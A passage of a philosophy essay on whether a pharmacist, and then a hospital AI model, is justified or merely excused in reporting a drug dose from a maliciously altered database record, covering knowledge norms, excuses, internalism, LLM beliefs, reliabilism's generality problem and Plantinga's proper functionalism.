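Step 2 is the easiest to reject. According to Littlejohn, Stewart Cohen agrees that facts beyond a person's evidence can affect what she ought to do, but denies that they can affect what she ought to believe. Cohen could then say that the pharmacist is justified in believing that 400 mg is safe, although nobody would be justified in giving it. Littlejohn objects that this breaks the connection between belief and action, since the pharmacist would be right to hold a belief that she would be wrong to act on. That result is uncomfortable, but so is Littlejohn's own conclusion that someone who reasoned flawlessly believed something she ought not to have believed.

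The argument also supports only a weaker claim than J=K. Boult's *Epistemic Normativity and the Justification-Excuse Distinction* (2017) describes a man who reads eight o'clock from a clock that stopped exactly twenty-four hours earlier. His belief is true, so acting on it needn't violate anyone's rights, but it isn't knowledge. Littlejohn needs a further argument to show that the man is unjustified. He observes that once I concede that I don't know it was you who spoiled my surprise party, I can't reasonably stay upset with you for spoiling it. That is persuasive when a person recognises their ignorance, but neither the man with the clock nor the pharmacist does, and Littlejohn grants that unrecognised ignorance is the hard part.

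### Is the appeal to excuses ad hoc?

Mikkel Gerken objected in 2011 that philosophers who defend knowledge norms have no independent reason to call the awkward cases excused. Boult explains that Gerken was criticising Keith DeRose's earlier account, on which a person who breaks a norm still acts properly in a secondary sense if she reasonably believes that she is following it. The pharmacist passes this test, because she reasonably thinks she knows the maximum dose. But a small child might see a realistic fake apple and act on the belief that it is an apple. Nobody would criticise the child, but she may be too young to have the concept of knowledge. If so, she can't believe that she knows it is an apple, and DeRose's account gives her no excuse. If we call her excused anyway, we seem to be doing so only to save the norm.

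Gerken also considered a weaker test, under which the child needs only good grounds for thinking that she knows, even if she can't form that thought. He replied that the mere existence of such grounds has too little to do with the child to excuse her. As Boult points out, Williamson's account doesn't face this problem, because a child who has no thoughts about knowledge can still do what someone disposed to know would do.

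Boult then raises a different objection, that an excuse seems too weak a defence for someone who has done everything right from her own point of view. He quotes an example from Baron in which a colleague tells a woman that nobody blames her for leaving a task undone, because she had given birth a few weeks earlier. If the task was never her job, she won't be entirely happy to be excused and may want to say that she did nothing wrong. The pharmacist might feel the same, since she looked up the dose where she was supposed to, but unlike the woman in Baron's example, she did end up with a false belief.

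A defender of Williamson can say that acting as a reliable believer would is an achievement, so this sort of excuse is a form of praise. But a person can do that by accident. Boult imagines that Bill has promised you some money and gives it to Mary, who is perfectly disguised as you. A promise-keeper would have done the same, but Bill handed over the money only because he felt like it, so he seems to deserve no credit. We could require that Bill also have the character of a promise-keeper, but a promise-breaker who has only just begun to reform, and so lacks that character, can surely have an excuse too.

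Boult's solution is that a person complies with the tertiary norm only if she exercises some cognitive ability, such as good eyesight or memory, or some intellectual virtue, such as conscientiousness, which nobody does by accident. The pharmacist exercises several abilities when she reads the screen correctly and remembers how reliable the database has been, and a small child has abilities of this kind too. Boult accepts that the account no longer treats ethics and epistemology entirely alike, since good eyesight has no obvious moral equivalent.

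### Lapses by careful people

Jessica Brown objects that the tertiary norm excuses too much. In an example that Heil quotes, two grandchildren have promised to collect their grandmother from the airport, and each underestimates the journey. Anna has driven the route regularly and never known it to take more than an hour, but a pile-up gridlocks the town. The other grandchild is flirting at an office party and decides by wishful thinking that half an hour will be enough, which it wouldn't be even in normal traffic. Only Anna seems excused. But suppose both are generally disposed to believe only what they know. Then whatever either of them believes is something a person with that disposition would believe, so the tertiary norm, read literally, excuses both. It would likewise excuse a careful pharmacist who for once guessed the dose because she wanted to go home.

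Williamson anticipated the difficulty and conceded that the condition might be "unhelpfully weak". Heil repairs it by dividing the general disposition to know into particular ways of knowing, such as perception, testimony, deduction and inference from long experience. A person is excused if she forms her belief in one of these ways and someone disposed to know in that way would believe the same thing in her situation. This excuses Anna, who inferred the length of the journey from long experience, but not the other grandchild, whose belief came from wishful thinking, which isn't a way of knowing.

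Heil supports this with the case of a mathematician who is short-sighted, gullible and wrong about most things, but reliably proves theorems. When a colleague interrupts him, he mixes up two variables without noticing and comes to believe a false result. He seems excused because he is skilled at mathematics, and his poor judgement elsewhere is irrelevant. One might still doubt that a proof with its variables mixed up is an instance of knowing by deduction. In *Justification, excuse, and dispositions to follow norms*, Larrauri Pertierra also modifies Williamson's framework to protect it from a common criticism.

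These repairs make it harder to show that complying with the tertiary norm gives *only* an excuse. Williamson argues for this with the case of Connie, who is disposed never to believe contradictions. A device scrambles her working memory, and she comes to believe that 179 is both prime and not prime. Since she has the right disposition, whatever she believes counts as what such a person would believe, so she complies with the tertiary norm. Yet her belief is plainly unjustified, so Williamson concludes that complying with the norm doesn't make a belief justified.

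However, this works only against the norm as he first stated it. Connie has a good disposition, but the device stops her from exercising it, much as packaging stops a fragile glass from breaking. If the norm instead requires a person to exercise a disposition to comply with the primary norm, Connie breaks it and the pharmacist complies with it, so Connie's case gives us no reason to deny that the pharmacist's belief is justified. It doesn't follow that the pharmacist's belief *is* justified. But Boult and Heil both move the tertiary norm in this direction, and a belief that meets their versions is very nearly what traditional epistemologists mean by a justified belief. Anyone who says such a belief is merely excused needs a separate argument that belief has a stricter norm, such as Littlejohn's argument from rights.

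### When is it blameless to break a norm?

Brown (2017), in *Blame and Wrongdoing*, looks for a condition C, covering both actions and beliefs, such that a person is blameless for violating a norm N if and only if C holds. She sets aside cases where a more important norm overrides N, such as leaving the dinner table early to save the Queen from terrorists. She focuses instead on cases like that of a doctor who kills a patient with a transfusion because a nurse has secretly poisoned the hospital's blood supply. Each of the conditions below would excuse somebody who deserves blame. Most of the examples concern a teacher and a child she knows is allergic to peanuts.

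| Proposed condition | Counterexample |
|---|---|
| She believes that she is not breaking the norm | The teacher refuses to believe an ingredients list that mentions peanuts |
| She doesn't believe that she is breaking it | The evidence is evenly balanced, so the teacher suspends judgement but serves the dish anyway |
| Her evidence makes it probable that she is not breaking it | The teacher hands over a sweet that is 95% likely to be free of peanuts |
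| She doesn't know that she is breaking it | The teacher believes on strong evidence that a sandwich contains peanuts, but is right only by luck, and serves it |
| She maximises expected value | Somebody believes in God for the rewards, on evidence that makes his existence 50% likely |

Brown also argues that a person can be blameless while knowing that she isn't doing what is objectively best. In a case from Frank Jackson, a doctor, Jill, can give her patient drug B, which will partly cure him. Of drugs A and C, one would cure him completely and the other would kill him, but she can't tell which. Suppose a complete cure is worth 100, a partial cure 80 and death −1,000. Giving B is then worth 80, while choosing between A and C at random has an expected value of 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × (−1,000) = −450. Jill gives B, knowing that one of the others would be better, and nobody would blame her.

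Explaining the pharmacist's blamelessness by her blameless belief that she has complied with the norm leads to a regress if the norm is to believe only truths. Her belief that she has complied is also false, so it breaks the norm too, and she would need a third blameless belief to excuse it, and so on without end. Brown leaves open whether some other account will succeed, perhaps one based on dispositions, or whether beliefs and actions need different accounts.

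Littlejohn offers a looser standard, drawn from Gardner's work on criminal law. A person should be excused if she meets our normative expectations by responding to the right considerations, weighing them sensibly and handling risk well. Littlejohn insists that an excused person, unlike someone who is exempt, remains answerable for what she did. This is one reason to doubt that an AI system could have an excuse.

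His treatment of risk can be written as a formula. Let p be the probability, on a person's evidence, that she is in a position to know something. Let a be how wrong it is to believe it when she isn't, and b how wrong it is not to believe it when she is. Believing then has an expected wrongness of (1 − p)a, and suspending judgement has one of pb. Believing is the better choice when

p > a / (a + b).

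If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5. Littlejohn is inclined to think that believing without knowledge is worse, which would raise the threshold. If it were nine times worse, the threshold would be 0.9. If the pharmacist's experience suggests that one record in ten thousand is false, and she is in a position to know the dose whenever the record is genuine, then p is 0.9999 and she easily meets the threshold. Brown had complained that a threshold of 0.52 would be too lax and one of 0.99 too strict. The formula explains why no single number seems right, since the threshold depends on how much worse one error is than the other, but nobody can measure that. Littlejohn accepts that we will never locate the threshold exactly.

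No general formula is secure, but the examples suggest that the pharmacist is excused because she was unaware of the break-in, her ignorance did not result from carelessness, the record's good history led her to trust it, and the risk of error was very small. If she had noticed a warning beside the figure and ignored it, she would have no such excuse.

All of this concerns ignorance of fact. The pharmacist knows that she should not believe figures from unreliable records, but doesn't know that this record is false. Another pharmacist, who understands the warning but believes the figure anyway because she thinks warnings have no bearing on what to believe, is ignorant of the norm. Brown reports wide agreement that blameless ignorance of fact excuses, but no agreement on whether blameless ignorance of moral norms does. Someone who sees nothing wrong with torturing a baby for fun may have had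 a terrible upbringing, but his ignorance also shows how bad he has become. Ignorance of an epistemic norm seems less damning, and it might excuse a trainee whose teachers had told her to ignore such warnings. Unlike the first pharmacist, who needs only a correct record, the trainee would still need her judgement corrected.

### What is verbal and what is substantive

Everyone in this dispute can agree that the pharmacist's belief is false, that she reasoned well, and that nobody should blame her. Part of the remaining disagreement is about words. In her book *Fallibilism* (2018), Brown reports the complaint that a deceived believer deserves something better than an excuse. Littlejohn asks what that could be. Brown does not challenge the knowledge norm there, and if the norm is genuine, the deceived person ought not to believe what she does. Calling her belief justified would then mean that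 she justifiably believes what she ought not to believe. Littlejohn suspects that some critics have in mind a subjective "ought", which depends on how things appear to the believer, whereas J=K concerns an objective one. If so, they could call the pharmacist's belief subjectively justified and he could call it excusable without disagreeing about her.

But there is also a substantive question about whether belief has an objective norm at all. If Egeland's mentalism is right, the pharmacist is justified and has nothing to be excused for. On Littlejohn's view, she ought not to have believed the screen, although she had no way of telling.

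It is hard to find a case that decides between these views. Suppose a technician who knows about the break-in overhears the pharmacist telephoning the ward. Both views can explain why he should interrupt her. Littlejohn can say her belief was unjustified all along, and Egeland can say the technician has evidence she lacks. In Bertrand's case, the innocent man's right not to be attacked was a reason to call the attack itself unjustified. But the pharmacist's belief harms no patient until somebody acts on it, so a patient's rights count against the belief only if a justified belief must also justify acting on it.

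## Do these terms apply to a system without a first-person perspective?

Egeland and Littlejohn disagree about the pharmacist, but both assume that she has a point of view. The figure on the screen seems right to her, she can say why she believes it, and the information she has guides what she does next. If the hospital's assistant takes her place, it is not obvious how much of this still applies. Theories of justification differ in how much of it they require, from all of it to very little.

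### Three meanings of "perspective"

A perspective can be a set of *seemings*, experiences in which something strikes a person as true. *Not So Phenomenal!* (Lasonen-Aarnio 2017) describes seemings as they are usually understood, as conscious states with a content and a felt character that can be more or less forceful. They are central to phenomenal conservatism, a theory associated with the philosopher Michael Huemer. On this theory, if something seems true to a person and she has no defeaters, this alone gives her some justification for believing it (Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Phenomenal Conservatism*). It seems to the pharmacist that the maximum is 400 mg, so she has some justification for believing that.

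Having a perspective can also mean having *access to one's reasons*. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, access internalists hold that a person with a justified belief is aware of its basis or could become aware of it. The pharmacist, for example, can point to the screen and to the database's good record.

Finally, a perspective can be *a body of information that guides behaviour*. A sleeping pharmacist still has a great deal of information about drugs, although she isn't thinking about any of it. Mentalism, which Egeland defends, may require no more than this. Feldman and Conee explain in *Internalism Defended* that a mentalist can count only occurrent states, which are active at the time, or can include dispositional ones, which a person has even while asleep. Either way, the states must belong to the person's mind. Feldman and Conee suspect that philosophers seldom distinguished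 mentalism from access internalism because they assumed that the two views pick out much the same things. That may be roughly true of human beings, but a machine could have plenty of information without having access to it.

Some internalists think that information can't justify anything without consciousness. Declan Smithies defends this view using philosophical zombies, imaginary creatures that function as we do but have no experiences. In *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States*, a post about his book *The Epistemic Role of Consciousness* (2019), he allows that zombies could have mental representations but denies that norms of justification apply to them. He concludes that zombies have no beliefs, only "z-liefs". In *The Mental Lives of Zombies*, he argues that they can't know anything about the world because consciousness is the ground of all justification.

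Smithies accepts unconscious representations because our best science needs them. In *Book Symposium*, Raleigh asks whether the same reasoning would support calling zombies rational or justified. He also asks how experience can play any causal role in someone's mental life if her zombie twin has all the same causes and effects without any experience. A zombie pharmacist would look up the record, read it and telephone the ward just as the real one does. If the real pharmacist believes the figure for a good reason, Smithies needs to explain what her experience adds to that.

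### Are current systems conscious?

People who write about language models usually assume the models are not conscious. They may well be right, but nobody has established it. *Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) reports that many theorists take consciousness to require closely integrated representations, emotional sensitivity and self-awareness, and calls it plausible that current systems do not meet these requirements.

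A model's own testimony does little to settle whether it has a first-person perspective. Developers train models on text full of people describing their experiences, and Grzankowski and colleagues point out that this alone could explain why a model produces similar descriptions. According to Zakharova's *Missing the Subject*, researchers call this the gaming problem, since a system could pass any test based on what it says by reproducing patterns from its training. This makes a model's claim to be conscious poor evidence, but it doesn't show that the claim is false. A more direct argument against model consciousness is that consciousness requires a body, which language models lack, but cognitive scientists disagree about whether it does. Any conclusion based on the assistant's lack of seemings therefore depends on an assumption that could be wrong.

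### Do language models have beliefs?

Mentalism requires mental states, though they may not have to be conscious. In the dosage case, the obvious candidate is a belief that the maximum is 400 mg.

Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, divide their title question into whether language models have internal representations of the world and whether they have stable dispositions to act. They take five conditions for representation from philosophical theories. An internal state should carry information about the world, affect what the system does, take part in something like ordinary reasoning, mirror the structure of what it represents, and result from a process of selection. They argue that language models meet all five.

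Their main example is Othello-GPT, a model that researchers trained on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. The researchers then trained a probe, a small separate program, to tell from the model's activations (the patterns of numbers inside the network as it runs) whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty. Its error rate was 1.7%. A probe might find information that the model never uses, so the researchers also edited the activations to match a different board, and the model's predicted moves changed to suit the new board. This matters for the dosage case because it shows that a model can build an internal representation of a situation from text alone, and that the representation can control what it outputs.

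Goldstein and Levinstein find the evidence on action inconclusive. Interpretationists hold that a system has beliefs and desires if attributing them is the best way to explain its behaviour. Agents that write software seem to qualify, because they break a goal into steps, run tests and change their plans when a test fails. But users set the goals, each session starts without memory of earlier ones, and a small change in the wording of a request can greatly change the behaviour. Goldstein and Levinstein consider this instability potentially the most serious threat to the idea that models have beliefs. One possible reply is that each session creates a separate agent with its own beliefs and desires. That would be enough for the dosage case, where the assistant only has to believe something for one conversation.

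Goldstein and Levinstein also discuss an argument based on work by Grace Helton, who holds that a person believes something only if she can change her mind when she meets strong evidence against it. Because a model's parameters stay fixed, it might seem to fail this test. They reply that models respond to new information in their context. They suggest that a model could have occurrent beliefs in its activations, while its parameters contain only dispositional representations that never respond to evidence and so are not subject to rational obligations. If so, a figure the assistant has just received from a database is a better candidate for a justified belief than anything it learned in training.

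Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc reject this approach in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025), where they describe text generation as a random walk. The model uses the text so far to compute a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and the software draws one. True and false continuations come from the same distribution, and nothing inside the system tests or withdraws a claim. They conclude that a language model has no mechanism for forming, holding or revising beliefs. In their view, retrieval and tools make the answers look more reliable without supplying that mechanism.

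Their description of the walk is accurate, but it proves less than they suggest. It establishes that the next token depends on the context, but not what computation connects the two. We could describe the pharmacist's speech in the same way, by assigning a probability to each word she might say next given what she has just seen and heard. In Othello-GPT, an internal representation of the board partly determines which continuations are more probable. Grzankowski and colleagues make a similar point about the complaint that models only predict the next word. To predict the next word after "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is", a system has to solve a small logic problem, so the prediction may well involve reasoning.

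People readily attribute beliefs to language models. Grzankowski and colleagues defend modest inflationism, the view that we can accept such attributions, unless we find good reason not to, when the mental state has a plausible and undemanding analysis. On one such analysis, to believe something is to have an internal state with the right content and the right causes and effects. They don't claim that this analysis is correct, only that we may speak of a model's beliefs if we make clear that this is what we mean. This is a sensible way to talk, but it doesn't settle whether epistemic norms apply to beliefs in this sense, since Smithies could accept everything they say and call the states z-liefs.

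Ma and Valton (2023), in *Toward an Ethics of AI Belief*, suggest a test that suits the dosage case. Someone who believes a proposition is disposed to reason and act in ways that would make sense if it were true. Suppose the nurse asks how many 20 mg tablets a patient may take in a day. An assistant given the falsified record will answer 20, and one given the correct record will answer 2. By this test, the first assistant believes that the maximum is 400 mg. Ma and Valton add that if "belief" is too strong a word, they could say "belief-like states" instead and lose very little. That substitution would matter more here, because the theories in dispute are theories of justified *belief*, and it is an open question whether they extend to anything else.

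Marchal and colleagues avoid the issue by defining an epistemic AI agent as something that pursues epistemic goals without sustained human input and actively shapes the information around it. This makes sense for their work on ethics and safety, since the nurse reads 400 mg whether or not the assistant believes it. But something can fit the definition without having any justified beliefs, and an assistant that only looks up one figure when asked hardly fits it, though its answer raises the same question.

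### The context window as evidence

We can keep much of the internalist's comparison without deciding whether the assistant has beliefs. If we treat whatever is in its context window as its evidence, we can construct two cases that match as closely as Norma and Vicki do.

Two hospitals, North and South, run copies of the same assistant. Each is testing a new drug that its database lists as "Compound 12". The two drugs are different, and neither appeared in the model's training text. At North the maximum daily dose is 400 mg. At South it is 40 mg, but an intruder has changed the record to 400 mg. Both copies receive the same instructions from the developer, the same question from a nurse, and the same text from the database.

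Write c_N and c_S for the two contexts and θ for the model's parameters. Since c_N = c_S, it follows that for every possible answer y,

P(y | c_N, θ) = P(y | c_S, θ).

If the software also makes the same random choices and does the calculations in the same way, both nurses receive the same words, but only the nurse at North receives a true answer. We have to stipulate that Norma's and Vicki's experiences match, whereas anyone with both transcripts can check that the nurses received the same words.

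South's assistant therefore could not have done better by reading or reasoning more carefully about the text it had. Because the two contexts are identical, any rule that takes a context and returns an answer must return the same answer at both hospitals, so a rule that made South's assistant withhold the false figure would also make North's withhold a true one. To tell the cases apart, the assistant would need more information, for instance from a second source, and the contexts would then differ. If justification depends only on the context and the parameters, the two answers are equally justified.

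However, two answers are also equally justified if neither is justified at all. The two hospitals' label printers also receive the same data and print the same label, and nobody thinks either printer has a justified belief. Nearly everyone grants that Norma is justified, so comparing her with Vicki gives us a reason to say the same of Vicki. With the assistants, we can't start by granting that North's answer is justified, because whether any such system can be justified is what's in dispute.

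An internalist therefore needs a reason to call North's answer justified that doesn't apply equally to the printer's label. The best candidate is that the assistant can use the record to work out the number of tablets, combine the figure with a note about the patient's kidneys, or say that the record doesn't answer the question, while the printer can only copy it. This makes it more natural to describe the record as evidence for the assistant than for the printer, although the difference may be only one of degree.

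### What the comparison leaves out

Vahid (2017), explaining the demon problem in *Internalism and externalism in epistemology*, describes the demon's world and the normal one as "phenomenologically identical", meaning that things feel the same to the people in both. Identical text doesn't guarantee anything about feelings. If the assistants have no experiences, their experiences match only trivially, as those of two stones do, so a phenomenal conservative has no reason to care about the comparison.

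A model also uses information from its training, not just its context. Suppose the drug were old and the training text had often given its maximum as 40 mg. The copies would still match, because they have the same parameters, but it would no longer be clear what evidence they had. A mentalist who counts only occurrent states would ask whether the figure of 40 mg became active while the assistant was answering. One who also counts dispositional states might say that the assistant had evidence against the record even if the figure never became active.

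It is also hard to say when a model "has" something it learned in training. Goldstein and Levinstein mention the reversal curse, where a model handles "A is B" but fails with "B is A". A model might name the drug when given its maximum dose but fail to give the dose when asked about the drug. The basic dosage case avoids this problem by assuming that training supplied no evidence against the record.

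"Compound 12" names a different drug at each hospital, so on the view of thought that Majors and Sawyer relied on, the two assistants may represent different things even though their texts are the same. We could avoid this problem by imagining a single drug whose true maximum differs between two possible worlds, but then nobody could compare the transcripts.

It is also unclear whether the context is *internal* to the system in the sense internalists need. The pharmacist's screen is outside her mind, while her experience of it is inside. The text returned by the database could be like the screen, and the activations it produces more like the experience. Littlejohn (2025), in *Notes to Internalist vs. Externalist Conceptions of Epistemic Justification*, refers to arguments by Gertler that philosophers don't understand the notion of the internal very well even for humans. The comparison holds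 either way, since the same text and the same parameters should produce the same activations.

### Can the assistant give its reasons?

If the nurse asks where the figure came from, the assistant will probably say that it came from the drug's record. That answer is correct and looks like the access to reasons that access internalists require, but Hila (2024) argues in *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models* that models have no such access. Hila uses Ernest Sosa's distinction between animal knowledge, which comes from reliable processes, and reflective knowledge, which also requires some awareness of how reliable those processes are. Someone who accepts a theorem because mathematicians do relies on a reliable source, but she has to follow the proof to have reflective knowledge of it. In Hila's view, language models have something like animal knowledge but can't tell why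 what they have learned is well founded, so they only pass on information that people have already reasoned out.

This is most convincing for what a model learned in training, since it usually can't trace a fact in its parameters back to a source. It is less convincing when the source is in the context, where the assistant can quote it. But a quotation gives only part of the basis for a belief. The pharmacist also remembers that the database has been accurate for years. An assistant that starts each session with no memory of earlier ones can't give any reason to trust the record itself unless the developer's instructions mention the database's history.

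Zakharova goes further and denies that current models introspect at all. She rejects a "lightweight" account, which counts any system as introspecting if it keeps track of its own mental states and can use that information in deciding what to do. One of her objections is that this covers many self-regulating systems that clearly don't introspect. Another is that introspection requires a subject who persists through the process, whereas a conversation with a model is a series of separate processing events, which may even take place in different data centres. She compares the model's apparent self-descriptions to a fictional character's diary, which can be rich and detailed without anyone having the thoughts in it. The dosage case may not require a subject who persists in this sense, because the assistant only has to keep track of its reasons for a few seconds. However, it does this largely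 by carrying a transcript from one step to the next, which is rather like keeping a diary.

Zakharova's remaining argument, which applies more directly to the assistant, is that genuine introspection is immune to what philosophers call error through misidentification. When I notice that I am in pain, I can't be right that somebody is in pain but wrong about who it is. A model's reports about itself, however, rest on text that would support the same reports about another system. In one experiment, Comsa and Shanahan asked a model to estimate its own temperature, the setting that controls how randomly it chooses words. Zakharova replies that the model could have inferred the answer from what it had already written, as any reader could.

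In the dosage case, too, when South's assistant says that it relied on the record, it may only be inferring what a system with that transcript probably did. Anyone who read North's transcript could draw the same conclusion. The inference could also be wrong, because a model that had learned the figure in training might answer from its parameters and then cite the record. An engineer could test this by changing the record and seeing whether the answer changed. The people who maintain the assistant may therefore have better access to its reasons than it does.

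An access internalist could respond by requiring a weaker form of access. The pharmacist's evidence is also public, and she checks it by looking at the screen again, much as the assistant can process the record again. If rechecking evidence this way counts as access, the assistant has some. Hila would not accept this response, because on Hila's version of internalism a person's access to her evidence must be internal and exclusive to her.

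### Which theories reach a verdict on the assistant?

On Smithies's theory, if the assistant isn't conscious, no norm of justification applies to it, so its answer is neither justified nor unjustified at either hospital. Under Huemer's principle of phenomenal conservatism, a seeming is enough for some justification, but the principle doesn't cover cases without a seeming. To deny that the assistant is justified, a phenomenal conservative would have to add that only a seeming can justify.

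Access internalism needs revision before it can be applied to the assistant. Its defenders have to say whether processing a record again counts as being aware of one's reasons, and whether the assistant also needs some grounds for trusting the record. If they agree with Hila, the assistant has no reflective justification, whether the record is true or false.

Mentalism applies to these answers only if the assistant's activations include beliefs or other mental states of the right kind. If they do, South's answer is exactly as justified as North's, and a mentalist has good reason to call both justified, since the record supports the figure and nothing counts against it. Someone could extend the theory by replacing "mental states" with "states that carry information and guide behaviour", but they would then have to explain why the printer isn't justified as well.

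J=K treats the two hospitals' answers differently even though the assistants match. South's answer is false, so it can't be knowledge, and if the assistant believes it, the belief isn't justified. North's may be knowledge, if a language model can know things. Defenders of J=K can call South's belief unjustified without settling whether the assistant has seemings or access to its reasons, but they still have to assume that it has beliefs. Theories that tie justification to reliability or proper function don't require a perspective in any of the three senses, so they can be extended from beliefs to outputs fairly easily.

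## Can reliability or proper function decide the matter?

Externalist theories of justification look suited to machines because, on these theories, an output's justification depends on how it was produced and how often such outputs are true. An engineer can investigate both without knowing whether the assistant has beliefs or experiences, just as anyone with a better thermometer can check how often another is right. In *Beyond Transparency*, Durán defends an externalist theory for algorithms in general, called computational reliabilism. It is an alternative to current approaches, which rely on transparency, or showing how an algorithm's inner functions and variables compute its output. Durán regards transparency as a form of justification internal to the algorithm.

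The trouble lies in deciding which outputs count as "such outputs".

### One answer, several processes

Reliability is a property of types of process, because a single event has no success rate. But every event belongs to many types. The pharmacist was consulting the database and also consulting an altered record, and whether Goldman's condition was met depends on which description we use. Philosophers call this the generality problem, and Conee and Feldman (1998) gave the standard statement of it.

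Some invented numbers show how much depends on the choice. Suppose the hospital's assistant is right on 95% of queries when nobody has tampered with the material it retrieves, and on 5% when somebody has. Suppose also that attackers tamper with 0.1% of queries. The assistant's overall reliability is then

0.999 × 0.95 + 0.001 × 0.05 = 0.9491,

or about 94.9%. If the 400 mg answer came from the process of answering with retrieval, that process is 94.9% reliable and the answer is presumably justified. If it came from the process of answering from altered material, that process is 5% reliable and the answer is unjustified.

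There are also types in between. Suppose that questions about doses make up 1% of all queries and that attackers target only these. One dose question in ten is then under attack, and the assistant's reliability on dose questions is 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.86.

| Process that produced the 400 mg answer | Share of queries | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| Answering with retrieval | 100% | 94.9% |
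| Answering a question about a dose with retrieval | 1% | 86% |
| Answering from material that somebody has altered | 0.1% | 5% |
| Answering this question from this record this morning | A single query | 0% |

Every row describes the same event correctly. The top row is too broad, because the 5% of wrong answers on untouched queries presumably include some hallucinations, and those also come from answering with retrieval. A figure the assistant made up would then be as well justified as the one it copied from the record. The bottom row is too narrow, because a process that occurs only once is either 100% or 0% reliable. Every true answer would then be justified and every false one unjustified, however the assistant arrived at it.

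### Choosing a process on principle

Somebody who already thinks the 400 mg answer is justified can cite the top row, and somebody who disagrees can cite the third. Conee and Feldman therefore require a solution to be principled, so that it doesn't just pick whichever type matches our intuitions about each case. They also require it to give plausible verdicts and to remain a form of reliabilism. They use William Alston's definition of reliability, on which a type of process is reliable if it would mostly produce truths across the many situations that people typically meet. This definition specifies the situations in which to test a type, but we still need a way to choose the type.

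The same parameters process every query, so one principled answer is that there is only one process, which takes the text in the context and returns a response. The break-in changed the text but not the process, so this answer rules out the third and fourth rows. However, the same process also writes poems and does arithmetic, so it is even broader than the process in the top row.

Juan Comesaña proposed a narrower type, defined by what a person believes and the evidence she believes it on, and Tolly builds on his proposal. For the assistant, the type might be reporting the figure in a drug's record on the basis of that record. This excludes hallucinated figures, which have no such basis, and misread figures, which conflict with the record. If the intruder altered one record in ten thousand and the assistant copies accurately, the process is 99.99% reliable. The 400 mg answer is then as well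 justified as the assistant's correct answers about other drugs, which seems right because the assistant reached them all in the same way.

This solution has two drawbacks. We have to describe the type in general terms, because "reporting that this drug's maximum is 400 mg because its record shows 400 mg" has given a false answer every time so far. We also have to say what the assistant's evidence is, and reliabilism was attractive for machines partly because it seemed to let us avoid that question.

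*Epistemic Agency and the Generality Problem* (2017) proposes that the relevant type of process depends on how an agent forms her degree of confidence in a belief. The pharmacist is confident because of the screen and the database's good history, so the relevant type is relying on a database with that history. A language model assigns probabilities to words, but these aren't obviously degrees of confidence in the claims the words express. The proposal also starts from the processes that play important roles in an epistemic agent's life, and the assistant may not be such an agent.

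### Plantinga's conditions for warrant

A process can also be reliable by accident. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Proper Functionalism* describes Alvin Plantinga's example of Sam, whose brain lesion gives him mostly false beliefs. One process caused by the lesion always makes him believe that he has a brain lesion. That belief is always true, but Sam doesn't thereby know that he has a lesion. Similarly, suppose a software bug removes a zero from exactly those figures that the intruder has multiplied by ten. The assistant would answer every query about those figures correctly, but only by luck.

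Plantinga's diagnosis is that Sam's faculties are not functioning properly. In *Warrant and Proper Function* (1993), he gives conditions for warrant in his own sense, which is whatever turns a true belief into knowledge. As a first approximation, a belief has warrant if and only if:

1. properly functioning faculties produced it;
2. the relevant part of their design plan aims at true beliefs;
3. the plan is a good one, so that beliefs formed in accordance with it, in the environment it is for, are very probably true;
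4. the believer is in an environment of that sort.

A design plan specifies how something is supposed to work, and Plantinga allows that evolution could supply one without a conscious designer. The second condition excludes a patient whose optimism helps him survive an illness but doesn't reflect his chances of recovery. The third excludes creatures that a well-meaning but incompetent angel has designed so badly that most of their beliefs are absurd.

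Plantinga illustrates the fourth condition by imagining that you have just passed a cognitive check-up when, without your knowledge, someone moves you to a planet near Alpha Centauri. The elephants there are invisible and give off radiation that makes people believe a trumpet is sounding nearby. An elephant walks past and you form that belief. Your faculties work perfectly, but they are in an unsuitable environment, like a car in good order under water. You may be entirely within your rights to believe that a trumpet is sounding, but the belief has little warrant.

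The assistant's faculties work properly in the dosage case, so the first condition holds, but the second is less certain. Carter (2023), in *Simion and Kelp on trustworthy AI*, describes ChatGPT as optimised for fluent conversation even when this makes it less accurate. If an assistant's design had only that purpose, none of its answers would have warrant, even those drawn from genuine records. But Carter was describing the ChatGPT of early 2023, and Plantinga allows different parts of a design to have different purposes. A hospital connects its assistant to a drug database to get correct figures, so that part of the design aims at truth.

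Although the dosage case resembles a failure of the fourth condition, in which the faculty works but the environment doesn't, the assistant is still in the hospital it serves, using its normal database, and only one record is wrong. Plantinga later saw that his conditions could not deal with such cases. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he imagined leaving his Chevrolet van in the football coach's parking space, where the coach's staff tow it away and destroy it. By luck, he has just won another Chevrolet van but hasn't heard. He tells you that he owns a Chevrolet van. His claim is true, but he doesn't know that it is, even though he is in the sort of environment that his faculties suit.

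He responded by distinguishing the maxi-environment, the general kind of surroundings a faculty is for, from the mini-environment, the circumstances in which it produces a particular belief. A belief can amount to knowledge only if the mini-environment is also favourable. The assistant's maxi-environment is suitable, but its mini-environment contains a forged record. This condition would matter even if the answer were true. Suppose the regulator had raised the maximum to 400 mg that night without telling the hospital. The figure the nurse read would then be true, but only by coincidence.

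Plantinga has admitted that several of his attempts to define "favourable" were unsatisfactory. The difficulty resembles the generality problem, because we have to decide which features of the surroundings make a mini-environment unfavourable. Plantinga denies that the generality problem affects his theory. He says he never claimed that a faculty's reliability determines how much warrant its beliefs have, so the lack of a list of faculties makes his theory incomplete but not wrong. This answers the objection about faculties but leaves open how to classify environments.

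Plantinga's treatment of testimony gives a clearer verdict. People naturally tend to believe what others tell them, which Thomas Reid called the principle of credulity. Plantinga holds that this tendency is meant for situations in which other people know the truth and are willing and able to share it. In the central cases, a hearer's belief has warrant only if the speaker holds the same belief with warrant. If we treat the database as a way for staff to pass on what they know, the 400 mg figure fails this test before the assistant reads it, because the intruder who entered it presumably didn't believe it.

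### Bergmann's account of justification

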